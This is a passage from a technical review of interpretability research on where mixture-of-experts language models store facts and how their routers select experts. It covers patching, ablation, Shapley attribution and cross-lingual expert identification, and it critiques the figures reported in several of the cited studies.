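A stricter test used only experts that had run in at least one of the two conditions. On 70 facts, the noise had made the router bring in one or two new experts, which allowed other pairings. The clean pair still did better than the average of these by 0.176 (0.068 to 0.281), though it may not have beaten every one. Lu and colleagues call this result "routed-set specificity", meaning that restoring the experts the router chose works better than restoring a different set of the same size. They don't claim that the two experts achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects.

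These results don't rule out a dominant expert for some facts. If one expert supplied most of the answer for occupations and a different one did so for countries, an experiment that tested expert 6 for every fact could miss both. The breakdown by relation hints at such variation. Expert 6 had an expert specificity of +0.206 on native languages and +0.179 on occupations, but −0.562 on genres and −0.557 on administrative locations. Each figure is based on only 6 to 12 facts.

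### Why simple dilution fails

One might expect a single expert to matter less in a layer that uses more of them. If all active experts contributed equally, each would supply 50% of a layer's rescue in Mixtral, which activates two per token, and 12.5% in Qwen3, which activates eight. A decisive single expert should then be easier to find in Mixtral.

In the experiment, expert 69 instead supplied about four times its equal share, even though seven other experts ran beside it. The controls for gate weight and patch size make it unlikely that the router simply concentrated its weight on this expert. *SAE Interprets MoE* reports a similar imbalance on general text. In layer 30, the largest of the eight gate weights averaged 23%, but the largest contribution to a feature averaged 51%. In layer 46, close to the layer that Lu and colleagues studied, over half of the features had exactly one expert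 that contributed at least 20%, and 93% had one or two. The number of experts a router selects is therefore a poor guide to how many make large contributions.

Mixtral is weaker evidence against the dilution account than Qwen3, which contradicts it. Expert 6 supplied 22% of Mixtral's rescue, well below half, but it was active for only 65% of the facts. An even split between the two active experts would therefore give it about 32%, which lies inside the confidence interval, so the result is compatible with two experts sharing the rescue.

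Expert specificity also exaggerates the contrast between Qwen3 and Mixtral, because it subtracts the average rescue of the other active experts. That average is lower when seven experts share the remainder than when one expert supplies all of it. If one Qwen3 expert supplies 0.463 of the layer's 0.901 rescue and the other seven supply the rest, its expert specificity is about +0.40, as observed. An expert with the same share of Mixtral's +0.457 would score only about +0.01, because the one other active expert would supply nearly as much. An expert that supplies half of a layer's rescue can therefore score near zero in a top-2 layer, so comparing shares of layer rescue is fairer than comparing the signs of the two scores.

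Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 experts per layer may allow narrower roles, while Mixtral's eight large experts each have to cover more. They also mention training data and the rules for spreading tokens evenly over experts as possible explanations. Comparing these two models can't separate the explanations, because the models differ in all of these respects, as well as in tokenizer and in the facts that survived the filters. Testing the first idea would require models trained on the same data in the same way, with only the number of experts changed.

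### Why a rescue doesn't show where a fact is stored

The patch for expert 69 comes from a run in which every earlier layer processed the real subject, so, like any late patch, it includes the results of all the earlier computation it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a neuron in the following layer combines the two words. Patching only the neuron's clean output restores "Prize", although the neuron could not have produced that output without the head.

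An expert could pass every control that Lu and colleagues applied without containing any facts, if it strengthened whatever place name was already present in its input. In the clean run, attention has brought "Virginia" to the final position, and the expert amplifies it. In the noised run, there is little to amplify. Patching the expert's clean output into the noised run would restore "Virginia", while a patch from another fact would not. The effect would also be large for questions about places and small for questions about genres. Lu and colleagues say that their effects don't identify where knowledge is stored.

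This possibility is more serious because layer 44 is close to the end of the model and the researchers patched only the last token, whereas studies of dense models generally place the recall of a subject's properties earlier and at the subject's own tokens. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined those tokens in two dense models, Qwen3 8B and LLaMA 3.1 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed the representation of the name through only a few layers and, at the layers they skipped, inserted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They then looked for a set of layers that still led to "German" but would no longer do so if any layer were removed.

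For most facts, these sets contained more than one layer, with gaps between the layers, and ended in the early or middle layers. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, usually longer and deeper in the model. If Qwen3's mixture-of-experts version works similarly, much of the retrieval would be complete before layer 44 and at a position that Lu and colleagues didn't patch. But the comparison is indirect, since Hochman and colleagues patched whole layers, including attention, in models without experts. They also cite earlier work in which some retrieval happens at the final position when the relation follows the subject, as in "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". Expert 69 could therefore be doing some of the retrieval itself.

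Lu and colleagues also did not remove expert 69 from the clean run, so the expert may not be necessary. It is not sufficient by itself either, since patching it did not make the true object the model's first choice in any of the 128 cases. This is to be expected, because the patch repaired about 8% of the damage.

Using a single false object per fact is a smaller problem than it might seem, because most of the increase in the margin came from raising the true object (such as "Virginia"), not from suppressing the false one (such as "Milan"). A higher logit for the true object accounted for +0.394 of the +0.463. Its probability rose in 67.2% of cases, and its rank in the whole vocabulary improved in 65.6%. Objects longer than one token and freely generated answers remain untested.

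The lack of a dense baseline is harder to work around. The hidden units of a dense feed-forward network can also be divided into groups, and the same group might supply half of a layer's rescue across facts. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the concentration in Qwen3 comes from having a router and separate experts. The routing was also fixed, so the result doesn't predict what would happen if the router in layer 44 selected experts again.

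### Other experiments on single experts

No one appears to have replicated the result independently so far. In the closest study, Bandarkar and colleagues looked for experts responsible for individual facts in the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen3 model. They excluded the last six layers, which they associate with formatting and producing the output, so their search could not have found an expert in layer 44. They also removed experts that ranked among the most heavily weighted on many questions. Expert 69, which is active for nine facts in ten, is the kind of general-purpose expert they wanted to avoid. Like Lu and colleagues, they say their method doesn't establish whether an expert stores a fact or supports some other step in retrieving it.

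*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether a prediction depends on one expert. The researchers set the weights of the top-weighted expert in a layer to zero and observed the effect on the next word. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 lowered the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. A single expert can have a large effect on a prediction, but this example doesn't test factual recall because "brain" is only a plausible continuation.

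Two other measures sound similar but can't confirm or refute the result. *What Gets Activated* (2026) also reports the causal effect of an expert, but measures it by changing the router's scores by one unit and recording how far the output distribution moves. This captures sensitivity to routing, whereas Lu and colleagues keep the routing fixed and change what the expert contributes. *Awakening Dormant Experts* uses the term "Rescue Gain" for the loss caused by removing an expert, so it doesn't measure the effect of restoring one.

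## Which experts does a fact need, and how many?

Patching showed that expert 69 could help a model recall a fact, but not that the model needed it to recall any fact. Removing experts from working runs tests whether they are needed. Models still recall most facts after losing half of their active experts in every layer, but removing about 20 experts chosen for one difficult question eliminates the correct answer in roughly 40% of cases.

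### Running fewer experts in every layer

Li and colleagues tested Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and Mixtral on 12 relations, including countries' capitals, people's birthplaces and the first letters of words. They reported the mean reciprocal rank and HIT@10, the share of prompts with the correct answer among the model's top ten predictions. In Qwen1.5-MoE, they applied the same restriction in all 24 layers.

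The four shared experts in this model act as one network four times as wide as a routed expert, so they contain half of the hidden units that run for each token. The second column shows the share of those units that remained in use.

| Experts running in every layer | Active width | HIT@10 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top routed expert only | 12.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Top two routed experts only | 25% | 0 | 0 |
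| Shared only | 50% | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Shared and second-ranked routed expert | 62.5% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Shared and top routed expert | 62.5% | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Shared and top two routed experts | 75% | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Shared and top four (default) | 100% | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Two of the configurations use the same number of hidden units, but one has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.59 and the other 0.01, so lost capacity alone can't explain these scores. The router's first-choice expert must do something that the second-choice expert can't replace. It may compute something different, or it may matter mainly because it has a larger gate weight. Li and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled the remaining weights, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

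Restricting every layer at once is also a harsh test, because each layer receives the damaged output of the layers before it and the damage accumulates. If each layer preserved 90% of the information the answer needs, for example, only 8% would be left after 24 layers. The restriction also applies to every token, so the model may lose its ability to parse the prompt or produce fluent text. A model that scores 0.01 with only the shared experts has stopped working as a whole, so the score doesn't show that the missing routed experts contained the facts.

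Success under the same restriction is much more informative, because it shows that the remaining experts are enough. OLMoE normally runs eight experts per token and has a HIT@10 of 0.83. Its HIT@10 was between 0.15 and 0.19 with one expert per layer, but 0.81 with three and 0.83 with four. For most of these prompts, OLMoE needs no more than three or four of its eight active experts in each layer.

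With a single expert per layer, Mixtral's HIT@10 fell only from 0.90 to 0.86 and its mean reciprocal rank from 0.73 to 0.67. This contradicts Li and colleagues' general conclusion that isolated experts can't manage complex knowledge tasks. Expert size may explain the difference. One Mixtral expert has 14,336 hidden units, more than the 8,192 in OLMoE's eight active experts combined.

### Blocking the highest-scoring experts

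Li and colleagues used the direct-effect score described earlier to find the experts that matter for a relation. They took the 100 neurons with the highest scores for the relation, counted how many belonged to each routed expert, and blocked the 1, 5 or 10 experts with the most of these neurons. They say OLMoE's router selects alternatives to the blocked experts, so they seem to have allowed rerouting. Each cell below shows the mean reciprocal rank with 0, 1, 5 and 10 experts blocked.

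| Relation | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.71, 0.68, 0.68, 0.40 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.76, 0.76 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.93 |
| Country's language | 0.94, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.96, 0.92, 0.87, 0.68 | 0.98, 0.98, 1.0, 0.97 |
| Birthplace | 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.80, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.87, 0.85, 0.83, 0.87 |
| Fruit's inside colour | 0.74, 0.68, 0.63, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.60, 0.52, 0.41 | 0.74, 0.75, 0.60, 0.56 |
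| Object's category | 0.83, 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.66 | 0.76, 0.75, 0.73, 0.72 |
| Work location | 0.45, 0.47, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.45, 0.52 | 0.61, 0.61, 0.59, 0.58 |

Li and colleagues report a 76% drop for OLMoE in the abstract of their published paper, but their own results don't support this. OLMoE's score on capital cities fell from 1.0 to 0.76, a drop of 24%, so they probably mistook the remaining score for the loss. The largest drop on any of the 12 relations was 46%, for fruit colours.

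With the correction, Qwen1.5-MoE loses more than OLMoE on capitals, although the abstract contrasts OLMoE's supposed collapse with a milder 43% drop in Qwen1.5-MoE on geographic tasks. Across the six relations in the table, OLMoE does lose the most, by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.08 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 0.06 for Mixtral. The table therefore supports only a much weaker version of the claim that OLMoE is the most fragile of the three.

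Two other statements in the paper conflict with the table. Li and colleagues write that OLMoE still scores 1.0 on capitals without its top five experts, but the table gives 0.76. They also write that blocking expert 56 in layer 13 lowers OLMoE's score by 30%. That expert ranked first for both capitals and birthplaces, yet in the table, blocking the top expert left the capitals score unchanged and lowered the birthplaces score by only 0.02.

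The figures for "layer efficiency" are inconsistent too. This measure divides the total gain from a model's feed-forward networks or experts by its number of layers. In the table, Qwen1.5-MoE scores 0.307 and the dense Qwen1.5-7B scores 0.203, an advantage of 51%. The introduction gives scores of 0.294 and 0.213 and a stated advantage of 37%. The advantage is given as 31% in the published abstract and 37% in the abstract of Li and colleagues' preprint.

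These percentages are weak evidence of where facts are. Qwen1.5-MoE's total gain is only 13% higher than its dense counterpart's, and the rest of its advantage comes from dividing the total by 24 layers instead of 32. Mixtral and the dense Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and score almost the same (0.212 and 0.211).

Despite these errors, the blocking experiment suggests that a few experts can matter a great deal for one relation and hardly at all for another. Blocking ten experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.7% of its routed experts, lowered its score on capitals by 44% but its score on languages by only 2%. Li and colleagues did not block ten random experts for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the drop depended on which experts were blocked. Mixtral's score on guessing the typical age for an occupation even rose from 0.35 to 0.58 with ten experts blocked. The researchers attribute a similar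 rise in Qwen1.5-MoE to a baseline close to chance.

These experts also aren't specific to one fact, or even to one relation. Expert 59 in layer 20 of Qwen1.5-MoE and expert 56 in layer 13 of OLMoE were each among the top five for capitals, languages and birthplaces. Both resemble expert 69 in Qwen3, which helped with many kinds of questions about places.

### Do shared experts do the general work?

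Li and colleagues propose a "basic-refinement" framework, in which shared experts do general work, such as recognising "Canada" as a country, and routed experts then refine the result into a specific answer, such as "Ottawa". Their main evidence is that Qwen1.5-MoE needs both kinds of experts, but it could also need both if the roles were reversed. A direct test would remove one kind of expert and measure separately how well the model recognises countries and recalls capitals.

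The neuron scores are evidence that shared experts do more than preparatory work. Shared experts make up 50% of the active width but contain about 75% of the 100 most important neurons and 62% of the top 300.

Li and colleagues also found that different prompts about capitals depend on many of the same neurons in the shared experts, while prompts about capitals and prompts about languages typically have less than 5% of these neurons in common. They conclude that the role of shared experts is "task-specific", which is hard to reconcile with calling them generalists. It seems more likely that a shared expert contains different groups of neurons for different relations, as a dense feed-forward network might. An editor therefore can't assume that facts are only in the routed experts.

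### Averaging over many combinations of experts

Removing experts one at a time can miss facts that several experts support. If either expert A or expert B is enough to produce an answer, removing only one of them has no effect because the other is still there.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, address this problem with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. The rule adds the members one at a time in some order and credits each with the change in the score when it joins. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

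$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \left[ V(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - V(S_i(R)) \right]$$

- $\phi_i$ is the value assigned to expert $i$.
- $n$ is the number of experts.
- $R$ is one order in which the experts could join.
- $S_i(R)$ is the set of experts that join before $i$ in that order.
- $V(S)$ is the model's score when only the experts in $S$ contribute.

In the example with A and B, whichever expert joins first gets all the credit, so each has a value of one half.

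Dixit and colleagues applied this method to all 256 experts in Mixtral. They sampled 1,000 orders because there are too many to test them all. They removed experts by leaving out their contributions. Even with a compressed version of the model, the computation took almost nine days on one GPU.

One of their tasks was to name the capitals of given countries. They mention 20 countries in their results and 30 in their methods. After one worked example (Madrid), the model answered 70% correctly, so the values for this task depend on only 14 or 21 correct answers.

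The first and last layers mattered most for capitals, and the middle layers contributed little. The other methods gave different results in Mixtral. Li and colleagues' top five experts for capitals were in layers 19 to 26, and Lu and colleagues chose layer 19. The direct-effect score, which ignores indirect effects, is biased toward late layers.

The Shapley value has a different bias. When experts are added in random order, half of the others are missing on average when a given expert joins, and a model missing that many may not be able to answer anything. Most of the credit could then go to experts the model needs to function at all. Consistent with this, a single expert in the first layer dominated in arithmetic, language identification and capitals, and removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from a baseline of 87.8%. Removing all seven other experts in that layer made no significant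 difference.

Dixit and colleagues also found that experts in later layers were more specialised. From the seventh layer on, an expert's value for one task predicted its value for related tasks well, but predicted its value in other domains poorly. Their only factual task was about capitals, so they couldn't check whether the same experts matter for other kinds of facts, such as birthplaces.

### One question, different experts in different languages

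All these experiments look for experts that help with a whole relation. Finding the experts used for a single fact requires runs where the model recalls it and runs where it doesn't. Translating the question can provide both, because models often recall a fact in one language but not in another, and their routing also changes with the language.

In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this change with translations of the same passages. For each passage, they averaged the router's weights over all tokens and compared the resulting distribution over experts with the one for the English version. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, routing differed most in the first and last layers and least in the middle. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, showed the pattern clearly for only a few languages, such as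 French and Chinese.

Other studies report the same general pattern. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B is most similar across languages in the middle layers. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares Hebrew with English and reports the lowest similarity in the deepest layers of every model tested. *RA-MoE* (2026) reports that the middle-layer experts that matter for a task are largely the same across languages. These experts overlapped about 8.4 times as much between languages on one task as they did between tasks, but the cross-language comparison used mathematics problems, not factual questions.

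These differences in routing affect performance. Chen and colleagues used forced rerouting to remove experts that the router selected mainly for one language, then tested the model on mathematics problems in that language. Average accuracy over eight languages fell from 84.5% to 73.1% when they removed experts in the early layers, to 78.4% in the late layers, and to 83.6% in the middle layers. In Swahili, removing the early-layer experts reduced accuracy from 54.8% to 6.8%. The middle layers contain fewer language-specific experts, so they removed fewer there, which could account for part of the difference.

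Bandarkar and colleagues (2025) also tested the opposite intervention. They identified the middle-layer experts that a model uses for a task in English, then made the router more likely to select them, or forced it to, for the same task in other languages. Average accuracy in those languages rose by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points on mathematics and by 0.7 to 1.0 on medical questions. Some failures in other languages therefore occur because the router doesn't select experts that could have helped. However, the gains are small, and both tasks involve reasoning as well as recall.

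### From mixed answers to a list of experts

Bandarkar and colleagues (2026) use this variation to look for the experts behind individual facts, with a method called Cross-lingual Inconsistency for Contrastive Identification (XICI). They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B 783 short questions, each in 12, 31 or 42 languages. One question asks which species people usually associate with the first stone tools, and the answer is *Homo habilis*.

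For each question, they divided the languages into those where the model answered correctly and those where it failed. They then looked for experts with larger gate weights in the correct group, averaging the weights over the entire sequence, including the model's answer.

An expert could have a larger weight for reasons unrelated to the fact, so the researchers applied three filters:

- They excluded the first and last six layers of Qwen3 and the first and last five mixture-of-experts layers of GLM, where routing depends heavily on the language.
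- They excluded experts that were among the 1% with the largest weights on more than 5% of a dataset's questions, because such experts probably have a general role. This removed about 5% of all experts.
- From an expert's weight on a question, they subtracted its average weight over all questions in the same language. An expert that runs often for any French text therefore doesn't stand out merely because the model answered in French.

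For each remaining expert, they compared the adjusted weights in the two groups with a one-sided Mann–Whitney test. This test ranks all the languages by weight and checks whether the correct ones rank higher than chance would predict. For example, if a model is right in three languages and wrong in three, there are 20 equally likely ways to place the correct languages in the ranking. An expert passes the 5% threshold only if its weight is larger in all three correct languages than in any of the others.

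The number of languages limits what this test can find. If a model answers correctly in only one of 12 languages, even a perfect ranking would occur by chance 1 time in 12, or 8%, so no expert can pass. With 42 languages, that probability is 2.4%. This helps explain why XICI found experts for all 246 questions with mixed answers in the 42-language dataset, but for only 233 of 358 in the 12-language dataset.

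With a 5% threshold, the test alone would also pass more than 200 experts per question by chance in the 36 remaining Qwen3 layers. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore also required the median weight to differ between the groups by at least 0.005 in Qwen3 and 0.01 in GLM. These differences are large relative to the average expert weight, which is about 0.008 in a layer of 128 experts. If more than 25 experts still qualified, they kept the 25 with the best combined rank on the test and the size of the difference. Raising this cap to 65 made little difference to the results.

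### How often the answer disappears

The researchers then used forced rerouting to remove all of a question's identified experts at once, and asked the question again in every language. As baselines, they removed either the experts identified for a different question or the same number of random experts from the layers that XICI searches.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with identified experts, out of those with mixed answers | 381 of 482 | 325 of 419 |
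| Average number of experts removed | 20.4 of 5,760 | 16.7 of 6,144 |
| Correct answers before removal, over all languages | 3,789 | 2,536 |
| Correct answers lost with the identified experts removed | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Lost with another question's experts removed | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Lost with random experts removed | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions with no correct answer left in any language | 69 (18%) | 38 (12%) |

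Bandarkar and colleagues say in their abstract that the correct answer disappeared in over 40% of cases. The rate works out at 43% for the two models combined, but it does not exceed 40% for Qwen3 alone.

The baseline that removes another question's experts is the more important of the two. If XICI had found experts that help with short factual questions in general, removing one question's experts should have disrupted other questions too. The loss on those other questions was only two to three points higher than with random experts, so most of the damage from removing a question's own experts is specific to that question.

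Neither baseline controls for how active the removed experts were. XICI selects experts with large gate weights on the question, whereas a random expert in these models runs for only about 6% of tokens. Removing experts the model was using would probably do more damage than removing mostly idle ones, regardless of what they contribute. A comparison with other active experts of similar gate weight, like Lu and colleagues' test of expert 69, would show how much of the 28-to-41-point gap between the identified experts and another question's experts remains after controlling for activity.

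Another problem is that the average weight covers the answer as well as the question. The sequence contains the words "Homo habilis" or a translation only in the languages where the model succeeds. An expert that responds to those words would have a larger weight in the correct group even if it played no part in recalling the fact. Removing such an expert should do no harm if it only processed the finished answer, but could make the answer wrong if it helped to complete the name after its first few letters. Measuring the weights only up to the first token of the answer would help to distinguish recalling the fact from completing the name.

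Bandarkar and colleagues also tried XICI with 11 English wordings of each question in place of 31 translations. Removing the identified experts eliminated 34.5% of correct answers in GLM and 18.2% in Qwen3, compared with 50.1% and 34.5% when they used translations of the same questions. In Qwen3, XICI identified about nine experts per question with either method, so the number removed doesn't explain the difference there. The English version is a weaker test because its wordings vary the routing less and there were fewer of them.

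This experiment also shows that recall can depend on wording within one language. Qwen3 answered 125 of 250 questions correctly in some English wordings and incorrectly in others.

### What the surviving answers suggest

More than half of the correct answers stayed correct, which fits Bandarkar and colleagues' argument that the models have redundant routes to a fact. Li and colleagues found that OLMoE works almost normally with only three of its eight active experts in each layer, which also fits that argument.

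Some of the survivors have simpler explanations. XICI could have missed experts that the answer needed, because it ignores the first and last layers, excludes generalists and requires a large difference in weight. It also can't detect an expert that contributes equally whether the model succeeds or fails. The fact could also be stored in a component that was never removed, such as attention or GLM's shared expert.

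Answers survived less often in GLM, which has a shared expert, than in Qwen3, which doesn't. This is only weak evidence against Li and colleagues' suggestion that shared experts provide a backup, because the researchers also removed more experts from GLM, and the two models differ in many other ways.

The experts that XICI identifies are spread over many layers. In Qwen3, it identifies an average of about 17 per question across 36 layers, so an editor that rewrites a single layer would reach at most a small part of the set. Most of the experts identified for one question are not identified for any other.

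*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) offers further evidence that some experts have narrow roles. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts and prompts to match each description. On its matching prompts, an expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select it in 80% of cases. This figure alone does not show a narrow role, because OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts and a random expert would be left out 87.5% of the time. The contrast with the matching prompts does support a narrow role, but the tests concern words and topics in general, not facts.

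Bandarkar and colleagues describe the identified experts as necessary but not sufficient. "Not sufficient" is well supported, because it didn't help to make the router favour these experts in the languages where the model had failed. The researchers suggest that the experts depend on information from earlier layers that was missing in those runs. "Necessary" is too strong for the set as a whole, because the model still gave most of the answers without it.

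There is no single number of experts that a fact needs, because the experiments measure different things. Running three experts in each of OLMoE's 16 layers uses up to 48 experts per token, which is an estimate of how many are enough to keep most answers. The 17 to 20 experts in XICI are an estimate of how many must be removed to lose an answer, and removing them works less than half of the time. The second number can be smaller than the first, because removing one expert can be enough to lose an answer that depends on many. It can also be larger, if several sets of experts can each produce the answer and every set has to be disrupted.

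### Facts that a model knows in every language

XICI can't be applied to a fact that a model recalls in every language, because there are no failures to compare with the successes. This rarely happened in the study, with 9 of 783 questions for GLM and 6 for Qwen3, but the researchers had deliberately chosen obscure questions. A fact such as the capital of France would be much more likely to fall into this group. (Questions that a model always gets wrong are also excluded, since there is no evidence that it knows the answer.)

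This limits what the results imply for editing. Lu and colleagues traced only facts that the model clearly knew, and edits that correct outdated facts also usually start from facts the model knows. XICI instead selects facts that the model recalls unreliably. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that such facts are the most likely to depend on a few experts, while a fact that the model can recall in dozens of languages can probably be reached by several routes.

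This argument is supported by the finding that removing the identified experts was markedly less effective for questions the model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. But those questions also provide few failures to use in identifying experts, so the test is more likely to pick the wrong ones. The same pattern would appear even if well-known facts were no more redundant than obscure ones.

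Adding more languages, which machine translation makes easy, would produce failures for better-known facts. But if a model fails only in languages it barely understands, such as Bambara for the models in the 2025 study, the comparison might identify experts it needs to understand the question rather than to recall the answer.

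## Does training spread facts across experts or gather them in a few?

Bandarkar and colleagues infer from their removal experiments that mixture-of-experts models store knowledge redundantly and disperse it widely. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove that such a model can keep every fact of one kind in a single expert. The claims don't necessarily conflict, because a model could spread facts in at least four ways, each detectable by a different experiment.

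| How facts could be spread | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Several experts in one layer add up to one answer | At a single token, deleting or restoring each active expert has an effect of similar size |
| Experts in many layers contribute to one answer | Removing experts from any one layer does little, but removing them from several layers loses the answer |
| Different wordings use different copies | Removing the experts that one wording needs leaves the answer to another wording intact, and vice versa |
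| One expert holds many unrelated facts | Removing one expert damages answers on unrelated subjects |

These possibilities are largely independent. A model could keep each fact in exactly one expert and still put capitals and chemical formulas in the same one. Some facts must share an expert, because CounterFact alone has over three times as many records as Qwen3-30B-A3B has experts. It is still unclear whether the facts in one expert have anything in common.

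Routing records alone can't show whether training spreads facts across experts or gathers them in a few. If two wordings of a question activate some different experts, the answer might still come from the experts that both activate, or from attention.

### One expert for each relation

Nandakumar and colleagues represent knowledge as a set of tasks. Each task has a table of subject–object pairs and a few sentence templates with blanks for the subject and object. For example, the template "_ is in _." and the pairs (Paris, France) and (Madrid, Spain) form one task, while "_ is spoken widely in _." with (English, Canada) and (Hindi, India) forms another.

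Their main theorem concerns a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and one expert per task, whose router picks a single expert for each token. For any finite set of tasks, weights exist that make the router send each sentence to its task's expert and make the model give valid next words a total probability as close to 1 as desired. The expert for a task with $T$ templates needs at most $LT + N$ hidden units, where $L$ is the length of the longest template and $N$ is an upper limit on the table's size.

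The construction separates the relation from the subject. One attention head produces a vector that depends on the template and the position in it, and the other produces a vector that depends only on the subject. The router uses only the template vector, so it sends "Paris is in" and "Madrid is in" to the same expert. Some of that expert's hidden units continue the template, and the rest act as a lookup table that maps the vector for Paris to one for France.

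An expert needs at most 250 hidden units for five templates of up to ten words and 200 pairs. By a companion theorem, a dense network could hold 50 such tasks in 12,500 units, but only 250 of them matter for any one task, and the router avoids computing the other 12,250. In this arrangement, every wording of a relation uses the same table, although separate facts about Paris are stored in separate experts.

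The proof assumes a model with one layer and one active expert, which rules out spreading a fact across layers or adding up the outputs of several experts. The templates must also identify the task early. "Paris is" and "English is" have the same template word, so a router that ignores the subject can't yet tell the two tasks apart. This seems to be a gap in the proof for early words, but the templates differ by the time the model has to name the object.

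The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Nandakumar and colleagues also trained one-layer models on relations from WikiData5M, a database of facts, with 200 pairs and five generated templates per relation. They plotted the routing for 20 tasks and seven experts, and found that training on next-word prediction left each task's tokens scattered across the experts, with or without a load-balancing loss. Only when they added a loss that rewarded the router for choosing an expert assigned to the task in advance did each task go mostly to one expert.

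All three versions had similar accuracy, so ordinary training does little to favor sorting facts by relation, at least in this small model. But the researchers didn't remove any experts, so the scattered routing could come from words such as "is spoken widely in", while a single expert still supplies the objects. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether findings from synthetic data carry over to real language.

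### Routing and the geometry of hidden states

The argument for scattered facts starts from the router itself. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, point out that a router's scores are a linear function of its input, so it must give similar vectors similar scores. They express this as a bound for two tokens with input vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$:

$$\|R u_i - R u_j\| \le \|R\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(u_i - u_j)\| + \|R(I-\Pi)(u_i - u_j)\|$$

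- $R$ is the router's matrix, with one row $e_n$ per expert.
- $\Pi$ keeps only the few directions in which the input vectors vary most.
- $I - \Pi$ keeps the remaining directions, so the last term is small if most of the variation lies in those few.

The converse of the bound doesn't hold, because two very different vectors can get the same scores if the router ignores the directions in which they differ. Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of tokens in 16 passages of web text, using the middle layers of five models, and found that similar vectors always had similar scores but dissimilar vectors sometimes did too. Their abstract therefore overstates the result when it calls similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. Similar scores don't guarantee identical experts either, since a tiny change can swap the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts.

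A hidden state reflects wording, style and the surrounding text as well as the fact in question, so two questions about one fact are sure to reach similar experts only if earlier layers have given them similar vectors. Wang and colleagues compared solutions to 30 competition math problems. Solutions to the same problem from two different models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same as one model's solutions to different problems. Style evidently affected routing about as much as content did. However, these were long chains of reasoning, and a short factual question leaves much less room for differences in style.

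Unrelated texts can also activate the same experts. In the late layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them, and their routing diverged only as the model generated an answer. When the researchers kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, the loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but substantially on generated text. A count of the experts active on prompts could therefore miss experts that matter for the answer.

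The geometric account is consistent with Nandakumar and colleagues' theoretical model. That model also has a linear router, and its attention heads arrange the hidden states so that the router can sort them by relation. The geometric account explains why similar inputs share experts, but it doesn't predict whether training will give questions about capitals similar hidden states.

### Token, topic or meaning

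Routing depends more on context in later layers. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and a programming context. In the first layer of GPT-OSS-20B, the two uses activated many of the same experts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The developers of OpenMoE, an earlier open model, had reported that its routing didn't depend on context. Wang and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training.

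*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* describes a similar test with "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The two uses shared 14% of their experts in each of the first two layers and 33% in the third. The test covers only one word in a model with 1,024 experts per layer, but it shows that this model doesn't route by token identity alone.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split each hidden state into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that doesn't. They then trained classifiers to recover the language, the token and its position from each part. Across six models, the part that affects the scores contained very little of this surface information in the middle layers, and the classifiers could recover it from that part only in the first and last layers.

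Ye and colleagues also recorded the top-ranked expert in each of nine middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B for about 10 million tokens. Individual experts handled unrelated concepts, but tokens that shared the same path, meaning the same top-ranked expert in all nine layers, usually had related meanings. For example, "overseas" shared a path with two Chinese words for the same idea. With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so a path can be much more specific than an expert. But because they started from tokens that shared a path, they didn't measure how often two wordings of the same fact share one.

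*What MoE Routing Controls* tests whether such paths influence predictions. The researchers identified the experts most often used for Chinese religious words in Qwen3-30B-A3B, then made the router favour them in the middle layers on neutral English prompts. The probability of English religious words rose from about 0.12% to 0.83%, seven times its level with a random path. In another test, promoting only the few experts shared by a concept's Chinese and English words raised the concept's probability by a factor of 2 to 4, while promoting experts across all the middle layers raised it by a factor of 17 to 28. The effect therefore comes from many layers together.

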